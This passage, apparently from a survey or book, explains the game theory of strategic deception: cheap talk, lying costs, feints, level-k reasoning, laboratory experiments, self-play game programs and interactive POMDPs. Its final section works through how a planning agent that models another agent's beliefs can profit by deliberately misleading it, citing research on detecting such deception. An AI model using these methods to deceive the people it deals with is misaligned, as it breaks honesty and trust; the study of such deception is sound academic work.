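There are other equilibria in which she reveals less. One has two intervals. Another is "babbling", in which she says the same things whatever the truth and the council ignores her. Sobel notes that babbling is an equilibrium even when the two sides want exactly the same thing. Wolitzky takes one argument for expecting the most informative equilibrium from Chen, Kartik and Sobel. An engineer with the cheapest possible bridge ought to be able to say so and be believed, because she has no reason to understate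 the cost. With two intervals, the council would spend £200,000 on that bridge. She wants £50,000, so she would rather tell the truth and get nothing. With three, it spends £67,000, which she prefers to nothing because it is closer to what she wants.

None of the three reports deceives the council in Sobel's sense. Whatever the true figure is, the other two reports would have ruled it out, so neither would have informed the council better. The damage arises because she would exaggerate if the council took exact figures at face value.

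The model has only one dimension, and advice can be more effective when there are more. In an example that Wolitzky takes from Chakraborty and Harbaugh, a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The seller cares only about making a sale, so the buyer learns nothing from claims that the goods are excellent. But the seller has no stake in which good the buyer takes, so the seller can truthfully say which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds.

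### Talk between opponents

When one side's gain is exactly the other's loss, messages that don't themselves change the payoffs convey no useful information. Crawford argues that if the sender's message were informative, the receiver's best response to it would raise the receiver's payoff and so lower the sender's, and the sender would do better to send an uninformative message. In equilibrium the receiver therefore ignores whatever the sender says. If Ann could announce "I have a winning card" without betting, she would say it with every card, and Bob would pay no attention. Her bet can influence him because she loses an extra 1 each time he calls a bluff.

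Yet Crawford points out that enemies do fool each other with what looks like cheap talk. Some of them may not reason all the way to equilibrium. Or the messages may not actually be cheap talk, or the receiver may not see them clearly.

### Feints

*Feints* (Hendricks and McAfee, 2006) develops the second explanation. An attacker divides one unit of force between two places, and only the attacker knows which place matters more. The defender gets a single noisy sighting that points to one of the places, then divides its own unit of force between them. The more force the attacker sends to a place, the more likely the sighting is to point there.

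The defender can't ignore this sighting the way Bob ignores Ann's announcement. If it did, the attacker would have no reason to waste troops on a feint and would send them all to the real target. The sighting would then be accurate, and the defender would be wrong to ignore it.

How the attacker feints depends on how well the defender can see. If the view is poor, a small diversion is enough to confuse the defender, so the attacker always diverts some troops but keeps more than half at the real target. The defender favours the place where it sees troops and is right more often than not. If the view is good, a small feint achieves little, and a large one would fail if the attacker always used it, because the defender would learn to expect the attack at the other place. So the attacker randomises between sending everything to the real target and using the larger part of its army as the diversion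 while attacking with the rest.

Suppose the view is almost perfect and only one of the places matters. The attacker must then send just over half its force to the wrong place to produce a false sighting. In equilibrium, the defender sends three quarters of its force wherever the sighting points. An all-out attack outnumbers that three quarters by a quarter of a unit. After a feint, slightly less than half a unit meets the defender's remaining quarter. The margin is almost the same, so the attacker is willing to do either. A defender that dislikes leaving either place undefended will face feints less than half the time. The sighting is therefore still good evidence, and each successful feint pushes the defender's belief away from the truth.

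Better surveillance can help the attacker in this model. The attacker's margin is half a unit when the defender's view is almost useless. It falls to zero when the chance that the sighting points to a place equals the share of troops there. As the view gets sharper still, the margin rises again, towards a quarter of a unit, because the attacker needs fewer troops to fake a sighting.

Feints also differ from Spence's education model because every worker in that model wants to look able, whereas an attacker heading for either of two places wants to look as if it is heading for the other. Hendricks and McAfee trace the idea to von Neumann and Morgenstern, who called it "inverted signalling" and had in mind poker, where players with strong hands like to look weak.

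Their main historical case is Operation Fortitude, in which the Allies pretended in 1944 that they would invade France at Calais. They invented an army group, with plywood aircraft and rubber landing craft, and nineteen German divisions stayed at Calais after the landings in Normandy. Crawford's *Lying for Strategic Advantage* treats the dummy army as nearly free talk and explains its success by assuming that players reason only a few steps ahead. Crawford's reading and theirs both seem partly right. Inflatable tanks were cheap, but the Allies also dropped two bombs on Calais for every one on Normandy, and they could have used those bombs elsewhere.

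### When lies have a price

Lying can also reduce the liar's payoff directly. A tax inspector may check the figures, falsifying accounts takes work, and many people dislike lying. Kartik's *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (2008) adds such a penalty to Sobel and Crawford's model. In its main example, a sender who claims *m* when the truth is *t* loses *k*(*m* − *t*)², where *k* sets the size of the penalty.

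In the engineer's example, with *k* at one quarter, Kartik's formula implies that she reports about £482,000 when the right amount is £300,000. The council knows how much she exaggerates and spends £300,000. She suffers the downside of lying and gains nothing, but she can't stop, because if she honestly reported £300,000, the council would assume that this figure was inflated too and spend only about £145,000.

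Referees who all add ten points to a candidate's score are in much the same position. But the engineer's scale stops at £1 million, which limits how far she can inflate her figures. She reports £1 million for every bridge that should cost about £800,000 or more, so the council can't tell these bridges apart. Kartik proves that some bunching of this kind occurs however large the penalty for lying, as long as no claim carries a smaller penalty than the truth for the highest type.

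Below £800,000, then, almost every report is a lie, but none deceives the council. Its typical error is about £26,000, compared with £126,000 when lying cost nothing and £50,000 if it handed the decision to the engineer. Wouter Dessein had shown that if lying costs nothing, handing over the decision is better in this setting whenever reports could convey any information. Kartik finds that a high enough cost of lying reverses this.

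As the cost of lying rises, reports approach the truth. As it falls to zero, nearly everyone claims to be at the top of the scale, and the results return to those of cheap talk. An intermediate cost can make communication possible where cheap talk would convey nothing. In the bridge example, this happens when the bias is at least a quarter but less than *k* plus a quarter.

Kartik points out that gullible listeners have a similar effect. If one council in five took every figure literally, the engineer would have a reason to exaggerate less, because a large exaggeration would lead such a council to spend more than even she wanted. Her restraint would make her reports more informative to the other four.

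### Programs that bluff without studying their opponents

If Ann bets with every winning card and a third of her losing ones, she earns exactly 1/3 on average whatever Bob does. When he calls more often, her extra winnings on winning cards cancel her extra losses on bluffs. More generally, in any two-player game of pure opposition, an equilibrium strategy guarantees its owner at least the value of the game, so a programmer who can find one needs no information about the opponent to secure that amount.

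Finding one is difficult in a large game. In chess, a player can simply choose the move that leads to the best position. Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025) explain in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* that when information is hidden, the value of a move also depends on what the player would have done with other cards. For example, Ann's bet with a losing card is worth something only because she would also have bet with a winning one.

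The first success was in heads-up poker, the two-player form of the game, where a program called Libratus beat champion players in 2017. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), it used aggressive "overbets", bets larger than the pot, which top players did not use at the time. In Ann's game, such bets are profitable as long as she also bluffs often enough.

Stratego was harder than poker. Each player secretly arranges forty pieces of different ranks and sees an enemy piece's rank only when it fights one of their own. A Texas hold'em player can have any of 1,326 hands, while Sokota and colleagues count more than 10³³ possible arrangements of Stratego pieces. *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepNash, a program that learned by playing against itself. It did not search ahead or keep an explicit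 estimate of the opponent's hidden pieces.

Simple self-play tends to cycle. In matching pennies, if one copy of the program favours heads, the other learns to exploit that, the first changes its strategy in response, and the cycle continues. Perolat and colleagues stopped this by penalising each copy for deviating from a fixed reference strategy. With the penalty, learning converges, though not yet to an equilibrium of the original game. They then used the resulting strategies as the new reference and repeated the process. In their matching-pennies illustration, both players start by showing heads 99.9% of the time. After the first round, one shows heads about 90% of the time and the other about 26%, and further rounds bring both towards 50%.

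DeepNash won 42 of 50 games on a Stratego website in April 2022 and ranked third on the site. Sokota and colleagues think this overstated its strength, because most strong players had left the site and those who remained didn't know they were facing a program. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who played it won.

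Their own program, Ataraxos, then beat Pim Niemeijer, the most decorated Stratego player, with 15 wins, 4 draws and 1 loss. The researchers had told him that it would not adapt to his play, so he could look for a weakness in one game and use it in the next. Experienced players found its hidden pieces hard to identify, and noticed that it used some bluffs less often than people do but also tried others that people consider far too risky.

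Unlike DeepNash, Ataraxos estimates what the opponent's hidden pieces are. Sokota and colleagues trained it to do this on games it had played against itself, so its guesses are suited to an opponent who plays as it does. It samples likely arrangements of the hidden pieces, plays each candidate move forward and adjusts its choice. This search raised its rating from 2095 to 2218. When the trained guesses were replaced with ones suited to an opponent who moves at random, the rating was still 2148, so the search helped even when the guesses modelled the opponent very poorly.

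Barrage, a shorter form of Stratego that demands more bluffing, gives clearer evidence. The part of the program that guesses hidden pieces was not ready when the matches began, so the program played the first three matches using its trained strategy without search. It still won 50-game series against three of the four top-ranked players in the world, including Niemeijer.

Programs have also beaten top human players at other games with hidden information. Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, trained a program for a war game by self-play, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (2025) describes a program that uses search to play Fog of War chess, where players see only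 part of the board. It beat the top-ranked player 16–4.

Perolat and colleagues quote von Neumann's remark that real life consists of bluffing and of wondering "what is the other man going to think I mean to do". DeepNash has no component that estimates this, but the answer still shapes how it plays. Ann's rate of one third came from Bob's payoffs and from what he would infer from a bet. A program trained by self-play can arrive at such a rate because its copy punishes any other, much as selection fitted the firefly's flash to the male's responses. The model of the other player is implicit in the strategy, and it describes a capable opponent in general instead of anyone in particular. (Language models that play poker are a different case, since they have also learned from what people write about bluffing.)

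An explicit model of a particular opponent is useful when that opponent makes mistakes. If Bob never calls, Ann's equilibrium strategy still earns her 1/3 a hand, but she could earn 1 by betting every time. If he always calls, she could earn 1/2 by never bluffing. Either change gives up her guaranteed 1/3, and once Bob noticed and adjusted, she would only break even.

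## Deceiving players who reason only a few steps ahead

In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the defeated general Cao Cao can escape by an easy main road or by the rough Huarong Road. His pursuer Kongming lies in ambush on the Huarong Road and lights campfires there. Cao Cao has learned from military texts that a commander makes a show of force where he is weak, so the fires deceive him even though they are an honest signal of where Kongming is. He takes them for a bluff, chooses the Huarong Road and runs into the ambush.

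In equilibrium this can't happen. The generals want opposite things and lighting a campfire takes almost no effort, so Cao Cao should ignore the fire, as Bob ignores whatever Ann says about her cards. Crawford discusses the story alongside the dummy army of 1944 and adds a second puzzle. In both cases the deceiver won the smaller of two prizes. Both generals preferred the main road, and an undefended Calais was worth more to the Allies than an undefended Normandy. If the Allies expected the Germans to fall for a feint, why didn't they feint at Normandy and attack Calais?

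### Level-k reasoning

Crawford drops the assumption that players' beliefs about each other are correct. In level-k reasoning, a player starts from a naive picture of how others behave, called level 0. A level-1 player best responds to level 0, a level-2 player best responds to level 1, and so on. Everyone above level 0 chooses rationally given their beliefs, but those beliefs may be wrong. Crawford (2024), in *Strategic Thinking*, traces the idea to John Maynard Keynes, who in 1936 compared professional investors to readers competing to pick the faces that other readers would pick. Keynes thought some of them practised "the fourth, fifth and higher degrees" of guessing what others would guess.

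The naive picture has to come from somewhere. Crawford's view is that people who hear a message, even an enemy's, first take in its literal meaning and only then ask why the enemy sent it. He therefore starts from a sender who tells the truth and a receiver who believes it. If the sender can name only two places, the first four levels look like this:

| Level | Sender | Receiver |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Tells the truth | Believes the message |
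| 1 | Lies, expecting a level-0 receiver to believe it | Inverts the message, expecting a level-1 sender to lie |
| 2 | Tells the truth, expecting a level-1 receiver to invert it | Believes the message, expecting a level-2 sender to tell the truth |
| 3 | Lies, expecting a level-2 receiver to believe it | Inverts the message, expecting a level-3 sender to lie |

On this numbering Cao Cao reasoned at level 1 and Kongming at level 2.

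The cognitive hierarchy model of Camerer, Ho and Chong is similar, but each player best responds to a mixture of all the lower levels instead of only the one just below. This can change the prediction. A level-2 sender who thinks that most receivers are at level 0 and the rest at level 1 will lie, because more of them will believe her than will invert what she says.

### The D-Day game

*Lying for Strategic Advantage* puts these types into a small game. The Allies announce a target, at no cost, and then attack Calais or Normandy while the Germans defend one of the two. A surprise at Calais is worth *a* to the Allies, where *a* is more than 1, and a surprise at Normandy is worth 1. An attack on a defended place is worth nothing. With *a* = 1.5, the payoffs are as follows, the Allies' first:

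| | Germans defend Normandy | Germans defend Calais |
|---|---|---|
| Allies attack Calais | 1.5, −1.5 | 0, 0 |
| Allies attack Normandy | 0, 0 | 1, −1 |

In the standard equilibrium the announcement makes no difference and both sides randomise, as in matching pennies. The Allies attack Calais with probability 0.4, so the Germans lose 0.6 on average wherever they defend. The Germans defend Normandy with probability 0.4, and the game is worth 0.6 to the Allies. The historical outcome, an attack on Normandy while the Germans defend Calais, has probability 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. It can therefore happen in equilibrium, but only by chance and not because of the dummy army.

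Now suppose each side may be naive or sophisticated. Naive senders are truth-tellers (levels 0 and 2) or liars (levels 1 and 3), and naive receivers are believers or inverters. Both kinds of naive sender attack Calais. A liar says "Normandy" and expects the Germans to believe it, while a level-2 truth-teller says "Calais" and expects them to defend Normandy instead, so each expects Calais, the more valuable target, to be undefended. In Crawford's model, the level-0 sender also attacks Calais. A sophisticated player knows how common each type is and plays an equilibrium strategy against the mixture, which includes other sophisticated players.

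Suppose that 50% of receivers are believers, 20% are inverters and 30% are sophisticated. Of the senders, 40% are truth-tellers, 40% are liars and 20% are sophisticated. In equilibrium, a sophisticated receiver defends Calais whatever the message, for reasons that will appear in a moment. A sophisticated sender then has four options:

| Says | Attacks | Receivers who defend the wrong place | Average gain |
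|---|---|---|---|
| Calais | Normandy | Believers and sophisticated receivers (80%) | 0.8 |
| Normandy | Calais | Believers (50%) | 0.75 |
| Normandy | Normandy | Inverters and sophisticated receivers (50%) | 0.5 |
| Calais | Calais | Inverters (20%) | 0.3 |

The best option is what the Allies did, and it earns more than the standard equilibrium's 0.6. This also answers the second puzzle, because the sender could fool the believers in either direction, but only an attack on Normandy also succeeds against the sophisticated receivers.

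A sophisticated receiver knows all this and still defends Calais, whichever message he hears, because he expects to lose less by leaving Normandy open. If he hears "Normandy", the sender must be a liar, who will attack Calais. If he hears "Calais", the sender is either a truth-teller (40% of all senders) or sophisticated (20%). By Bayes' rule, the chance that she is sophisticated and will attack Normandy is 0.2 / (0.4 + 0.2) = 1/3. His average loss is then 1/3 × 1, or about 0.33, if he defends Calais and 2/3 × 1.5 = 1 if he defends Normandy.

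He hasn't been deceived, at least on Sobel's definition, because the message "Calais" leaves him thinking that an attack on Normandy has a one-in-three chance, whereas "Normandy" would have convinced him that it had none. Only the believers are deceived. A sophisticated receiver loses 0.2 on average over all the senders he might meet, an inverter 0.6 and a believer 0.8.

The result depends on the mix of player types. If the inverters stay at 20% and the believers rise above about 53%, the better plan is to say "Normandy" and attack Calais, because enough believers will leave Calais, the bigger prize, undefended. Crawford thinks such a large share of believers is less realistic. Naive senders never attack Normandy, so across all pairs of players the historical outcome occurs only 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the time, less often than in the standard equilibrium. The model therefore makes D-Day likely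 only if we assume the Allied planners were sophisticated.

When sophisticated players are common, they protect the naive. Suppose that 80% of senders are sophisticated, 10% are truth-tellers and 10% are liars, while 60% of receivers are sophisticated, 30% are believers and 10% are inverters. A sophisticated receiver who always defended Calais would now lose too often at Normandy, so sophisticated players on both sides have to randomise. Naive senders always attack Calais, and sophisticated senders attack it just rarely enough that the overall chance of an attack there is 0.4 after either message. At that probability, it makes no difference how receivers treat the message, so believers, inverters and sophisticated receivers all lose 0.6, as in the standard equilibrium. This is less than the 0.8 that believers lost before, but three times what sophisticated receivers lost. A truth-teller's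 average gain rises from 0.3 to 0.6 because sophisticated receivers no longer always guard Calais, while a liar's falls from 0.75 to 0.6 because there are fewer believers to fool.

### Exaggeration in the laboratory

Crawford's game was a theoretical model of one battle. *Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009) tested level-k reasoning on 60 Caltech students, using a simplified form of the Crawford–Sobel game in which a biased engineer advises a council. The sender sees a secret number from 1 to 5 and sends the receiver a number, which may or may not be the secret one. The receiver then picks a number and earns more points the closer it is to the secret number, up to 110. The sender wants the receiver to pick the secret number plus a bias of 0, 1 or 2, and both players know the bias.

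Starting from truthful senders, each level has its own degree of exaggeration. The table shows what senders say when the bias is 1.

| Secret number | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 0 says | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Level 1 says | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Level 2 says | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Level 3 says | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Receivers at each level try to subtract the exaggeration they expect. In equilibrium, by contrast, a sender with a bias of 1 can convey at most whether the secret number is 1 or something higher. With a bias of 2 she can convey nothing, so the receiver should always pick 3.

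In the main version of the experiment, groups of six students played 45 rounds with changing partners. The table compares the results with the most informative equilibrium. The correlation is between the secret number and the receiver's pick, so it would be 1 if receivers always learned the truth and 0 if they learned nothing.

| Bias | Correlation in equilibrium | Correlation observed | Receiver's points in equilibrium | Receiver's points observed |
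|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.86 | 110.0 | 101.3 |
| 1 | 0.65 | 0.49 | 91.4 | 86.9 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.32 | 80.8 | 80.6 |

Senders revealed less as their bias grew, as Crawford and Sobel's theory predicts. But senders with a bias of 2 still revealed a good deal about the secret number, and receivers paid attention to it. Wang and colleagues call this overcommunication. Receivers earned only about what they would have earned by ignoring every message and picking 3. In Crawford's reading, they believed the messages too readily. At a bias of 1, messages helped to distinguish among the numbers 2 to 5, which shouldn't happen in equilibrium, but receivers' picks followed the secret number less closely than the most informative equilibrium would allow.

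Senders lied in the direction that would profit them if the receiver believed them. When they had a bias, they sent the number 1 in only 8% of rounds. Wang and colleagues classified 17 senders by their messages across all rounds. One fitted level 0, four fitted level 1, three fitted level 2, and four fitted the equilibrium strategy, which in this game is the same as level 3. Four came closest to the best response to how receivers actually behaved, and the last did not fit any of these well.

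The messages alone can't show how senders chose them, so the researchers also tracked some senders' eyes as they studied the payoff table. These senders spent about five times as long on the row for the true number as on any other row. A receiver doesn't know the true number and has to consider all five, so the senders seem to have failed to take the receiver's point of view. The payoffs that senders looked at also tended to match their levels. For five of the six tracked senders at levels 1 and 2, the level that best matched where they looked was the one the researchers had assigned from their messages.

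When senders lied, their pupils widened just after they chose a message, by about 2% for each step between the message and the truth. Pupils widen with both mental effort and stress, so this could reflect the work of planning a lie or guilt about telling it. Wang and colleagues lean towards effort because, with a bias of 2, senders who looked more at the receiver's payoffs told larger lies, whereas guilt about the receiver's losses should have made them more honest. That inference seems shaky, because a sender may study the receiver's payoffs in order to plan the lie.

 

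Senders' eye movements also helped reveal the secret number. A statistical model that used the message and the rows a sender looked at longest got the number wrong 29% of the time with a bias of 1 and 38% with a bias of 2, while the receivers got it wrong 59% and 78% of the time. Receivers would have earned 16 to 21% more by following the model. But the data came from only ten senders, who had to read the payoff table to work out their bias and didn't know that anyone would use their gaze to infer the number. Senders who knew might look at the wrong rows on purpose.

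### Bets that nobody should accept

People can also mislead themselves about what others know, even when nobody sends them a message. Brocas, Carrillo and colleagues (2014) studied this with a betting game in *Imperfect Choice or Imperfect Attention?*. Three states, A, B and C, are equally likely. Player 1 learns only whether the state is C, and player 2 learns only whether it is A. Each then decides whether to bet. If both bet, they get the payoffs in the table. Otherwise, each gets 10.

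| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

Suppose player 1 learns that the state is A or B. He should decline to bet, even though the average of his payoffs, 25 and 5, is 15, which is more than 10. In state A player 2 knows the state and would get 0, so she won't bet. Player 1's bet can therefore only take effect in state B, where it pays him 5. Suppose instead that player 2 learns that the state is B or C. She should decline too, even though her average is 17.5, because if player 1 has reasoned correctly he bets only in C, where she gets 5, so no bet takes place.

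Here Brocas and colleagues take level 0 to be someone who bets at random. A level-1 player compares the average with 10 and bets in both of these cases. At level 2, player 1 sees that player 2 won't bet in state A, so he declines. Player 2 still bets at level 2, because she expects a level-1 opponent to bet in every state. She declines only at level 3. Crawford compares the level-1 player to someone who is rational but not suspicious enough of offers that look too good to be true.

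In the main experiment, 58 students played 40 rounds with five sets of payoffs and their mirror images. In some games the equilibrium choice was to bet, so a general taste for gambling couldn't explain every mistake. Students who knew the exact state almost always chose correctly. Where simple averaging gave the wrong answer, those who needed one step of reasoning about the other player made the equilibrium choice 63% of the time at Caltech and 48% at UCLA. Those who needed two steps did so only 27% and 22% of the time.

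The payoffs were hidden in boxes on a screen, and a student had to hold down a mouse button to see each one. The boxes a student opened therefore show whether she could have done the reasoning. In the example, player 1's decision depends on player 2's payoff in state A, so player 2 has to check that payoff even when she knows that the state isn't A and she can't receive it. A level-1 or level-2 player has no reason to open that box.

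A statistical procedure sorted the students into four groups by what they looked at and chose. The percentages show how often students opened every box they needed and also made the equilibrium choice. On the earnings scale, 0 is what random choice would earn and 1 is the most anyone could earn given how the others played.

| Closest level | Students | One step needed | Two steps needed | Earnings, one step | Earnings, two steps |
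|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Level 3 | 7 | 95% | 58% | 0.79 | −0.03 |
| No clear level | 12 | 73% | 21% | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Level 2 | 18 | 57% | 15% | 0.17 | 0.60 |
| Level 1 | 21 | 18% | 4% | −0.34 | 0.59 |

The students' behavior matches the levels only loosely. Level-2 players should never open all the boxes when two steps are needed, but the group closest to level 2 did so 59% of the time. The 12 students with no clear level usually opened every box they needed but often made the wrong choice in the harder cases, so inattention doesn't explain their mistakes.

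### How much depends on level 0

Level-0 players were assumed to be truthful in the D-Day and exaggeration games but to act at random in the betting game. A theorist who can choose a different level-0 behaviour for each game can explain many results after the fact. The choice also affects whether the model predicts deception. If level-0 senders in the D-Day game sent random messages, level-1 receivers would ignore them, level-2 senders would know this, and nobody at any level would be deceived.

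Crawford's defence is a general rule that level 0 is literal when there are messages and random when there aren't. He says the evidence for the literal part is limited, though the exaggeration experiment supports it, since senders shaded their messages in the direction that would benefit them if receivers took the messages literally. He also stresses that level 0 need not describe any real player, only the starting point for other players' reasoning. This fits the finding that just one sender in 17 was consistently truthful.

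Games with only two messages are a weak test of how many steps ahead a player reasons. Telling the truth fits levels 0 and 2, and lying fits levels 1 and 3, so a single choice always fits some level. With five numbers and several biases, a player's choices are much less likely to fit a level by chance. The numbering still depends on how level 0 is defined. Brocas and colleagues note that if level 0 players in their game avoided bets that were sure to lose, the behaviour they call level 2 would become level 1.

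### Rival explanations

One rival to level-k reasoning is quantal response equilibrium, in which players make mistakes, but less often when the loss is larger, and everyone correctly allows for everyone else's mistakes. Hongbin Cai and Wang had earlier suggested it as another explanation of overcommunication. Crawford objects that it is more demanding for players than ordinary equilibrium, because someone who can't work out the equilibrium must somehow know how noisy everyone else's choices are. It can also be too flexible. Haile and colleagues showed in 2008 that it can fit any data perfectly when there is one observation per player in each game and no limit on the form of the errors. Later versions rule out some results by requiring better choices to be more likely than worse ones.

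The betting experiment partly supports both sides. The 12 students who looked at everything and still chose badly behaved as noisy choice would predict. But students made almost no mistakes when they knew the state and a great many when they had to reason about the other player, and a single level of noise would not easily produce both results.

Cursed equilibrium is another rival explanation, in which players correctly predict how often others will bet but underestimate how much those decisions depend on what the others know. A fully cursed player looks only at her own payoffs and averages them, as a level-1 player does, so the behaviour of the 21 students closest to level 1 supports both theories equally. A mixture of fully cursed and fully rational players would still not explain the two middle groups, about half of the students.

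When senders have a reason to exaggerate, a dislike of lying could also explain why they are more truthful than in equilibrium, as in Kartik's model. Senders may both dislike lying and use level-k reasoning, and the pupil measurements can't separate the two explanations.

### Practice

*Structural Models of Nonequilibrium Strategic Thinking*, a survey by Crawford, Costa-Gomes and Iriberri, also concludes that experience moves people towards equilibrium. If so, level-k deception should work best on newcomers and in situations without close precedents, such as an invasion.

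The two experiments suggest that players can be slow to learn. Over 45 rounds of the exaggeration game, behaviour in the rounds with a bias drifted only slightly towards equilibrium. In the betting game, students saw the outcome after every round but improved only modestly over 40 rounds. The improvement came from the groups closest to levels 2 and 3, and the other two groups showed no sign of learning. In a separate session, 20 students played for five times the stakes, earning about $100 each, and chose no better.

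Experience may not remove naive players altogether. In the D-Day game, sophisticated players earn more than naive ones as long as sophisticated players are rare, so their numbers should grow. Crawford suggests that this growth stops once they are common enough to protect the naive players, because every type then earns the same and nobody has a reason to change.

### Reasoning too far ahead

Receivers at higher levels don't always do better. In the D-Day game, level-0 and level-2 receivers both believe the message, so a level-1 liar takes Calais from either. Receivers at levels 1 and 3 assume the opposite of what she says and defend Calais.

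In the exaggeration game, suppose that the secret number is 2, the bias is 1 and the receiver believes whatever he hears. A level-1 sender says 3 and gets the full 110 points, while a truthful sender gets 90. A level-3 sender says 5, because he expects the receiver to discount the number heavily, and gets only 57.

The same thing happened to the seven most careful reasoners in the betting experiment. They earned the most when one step of reasoning was enough, but did no better than chance when two steps were needed. The students who had averaged their own payoffs did well in those cases. So many opponents were betting when they shouldn't that betting against them was profitable, but the careful reasoners declined to bet because they expected the others to be as careful as they were.

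## Algorithms that model what other agents think

Level-k reasoning fixes a player's beliefs about the opponent in advance. A program that meets the same opponent repeatedly can do better by revising those beliefs as it plays. The best-known general procedure for this is the interactive POMDP. *A Framework for Sequential Planning in Multi-Agent Settings* (Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi, 2011; first published in 2005) builds it from a model of a single agent.

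That simpler model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), describes an agent acting in a world it can't fully see. In the standard example, Ann faces two doors, one hiding a prize and the other a tiger. She gains 10 points if she opens the door to the prize and loses 100 if she opens the door to the tiger. Each turn, she can open a door or give up 1 point to listen for a growl, which she hears from the correct side 85% of the time. One growl from the left makes her 85% sure that the tiger is there. If she looks only one turn ahead, she will open the right-hand door only when she is more than 90% sure, so she listens again. A second growl from the left makes her 97% sure, and she opens the right-hand door.

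Now Bob joins her, with the same choices and his own imperfect hearing. Whenever either of them opens a door, the game places the tiger at random again. An ordinary POMDP can only treat Bob as noise, for example as a fixed 10% chance each turn that each door opens. An interactive POMDP gives Ann a model of him, and each turn has four steps:

1. Ann holds a belief about pairs. Each pair consists of a place where the tiger might be and a type that Bob might be. His type includes his payoffs, his hearing and his own current belief.
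2. For each possible type, she solves Bob's decision problem as if it were her own, which tells her what he would do.
3. She chooses the action with the highest expected payoff, counting later turns as well as this one.
4. She observes the result and updates her belief about the tiger and about Bob, including what he has probably just learned.

Write *s* for the state of the world, *θ* for Bob's type, *x* for Ann's action, *y* for Bob's and *o* for what she observes. Primes mark the new state, type and belief. The update is

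*b*′(*s*′, *θ*′) = *β* × Σ *b*(*s*, *θ*) × Pr(*y* | *θ*) × Pr(*s*′ | *s*, *x*, *y*) × Pr(*o* | *s*′, *x*, *y*) × Pr(*θ*′ | *θ*, *s*′, *x*, *y*)

where the sum runs over all old states, old types and actions of Bob's, and *β* makes the new probabilities add up to one. In words: take the old belief, multiply by the chance that such a Bob would act this way, by the chance that the world would then change in this way, and by the chance that Ann would observe what she did. The last factor is the chance that Bob ends up with the new type. To find it, Ann has to go through everything Bob might have observed and carry out his update for him.

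Suppose Ann models Bob as someone who ignores her and opens a door once he is more than 90% sure. Both listen on the first turn, and she hears a growl from the left. Her new belief is as follows.

| | Bob is 85% sure of left | Bob is 85% sure of right |
|---|---|---|
| Tiger on the left | 0.7225 | 0.1275 |
| Tiger on the right | 0.0225 | 0.1275 |

She therefore expects him to listen again. His second growl will come from the same side as his first with probability 0.745, and he will then be 97% sure. So she puts the probability that he opens a door at zero on the first two turns and about three in four on the third, when her own evidence may become worthless. A fixed noise rate can't represent this change between turns.

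The computation required grows quickly with the depth of nesting. If Ann considers *M* models of Bob at each level and reasons *l* levels deep, she has to solve on the order of *M*ˡ ordinary POMDPs. With ten models per level, that is 10 problems at level 1, 100 at level 2 and 1,000 at level 3, and even a single POMDP is hard to solve. Unlimited nesting isn't computable. *Monte Carlo Sampling Methods for Approximating Interactive POMDPs* (Doshi and Gmytrasiewicz, 2014) reduces the computation by tracking a random sample of the possible beliefs at each level. Sampling makes the beliefs manageable but does not reduce the number of plans the agent has to compare.

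### Where deception enters

Nothing in this procedure mentions deception. Gmytrasiewicz and Doshi assume that agents can't see or alter each other's models directly, so Ann can change Bob's beliefs only through what he observes. But her choice of action depends on its long-run value:

*V*(*b*) = the highest, over her actions *x*, of [expected payoff now + *γ* × Σ Pr(*o* | *x*, *b*) × *V*(*b*′)]

Here *γ* is a number below one that discounts future payoffs. Ann's next belief, *b*′, includes what Bob will believe, which affects what he does next. *Mitigating Deception in a Cognitive Hierarchy with Off-Policy Counterfactual Anomaly Detection* (Alon, Barnby and colleagues, 2024) separates an action's immediate payoff from the delayed payoff that comes from its effect on Bob's belief. Ann's delayed payoff is usually higher if she informs Bob when they want the same thing, but when they don't,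 it can be higher if she acts like a different type of player.

One of their games, adapted from an example by the game theorist Shmuel Zamir, shows how. Chance picks one of two payoff tables and keeps it for 12 rounds. Each round, Ann picks a row and Bob picks a column at the same time. The numbers are Ann's gains and Bob's losses, and neither player sees them until the end.

| | Left | Middle | Right |
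|---|---|---|---|
| Table 1, top row | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Table 1, bottom row | 4 | 0 | −2 |
| Table 2, top row | 0 | 4 | −2 |
| Table 2, bottom row | 0 | 4 | 2 |

Suppose Ann knows which table is in use and Bob knows that she knows. (In the simulations she had only an even chance of knowing.) If Ann doesn't model Bob and treats each column as equally likely, then in Table 1 the top row is worth 2 to her on average and the bottom row 2/3, so she plays top. In Table 2 she would play bottom.

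Bob models Ann as this kind of player. In round 1 he has no evidence, and he loses 2 on average whichever column he picks. If she plays top, he concludes that they are in Table 1 and picks the middle column from then on, so she earns zero in each later round. Over 12 rounds, an honest Ann can expect a total of about 2.

If Ann models this Bob, she plays bottom in round 1. If Bob picks at random, she gets 4/3 less on average than she would by playing top. In round 2, Bob is almost certain that they are in Table 2, because the Ann he models would hardly ever play bottom in Table 1. He picks left, expecting to lose nothing, and loses 4. Left gives Ann 4 in either row, so she loses nothing by continuing to play bottom, and Bob takes each repetition as further evidence that they are in Table 2. Her expected total is about 45. In the simulations, the gap between the two players' rewards averaged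 7 points a round, out of a possible 8.

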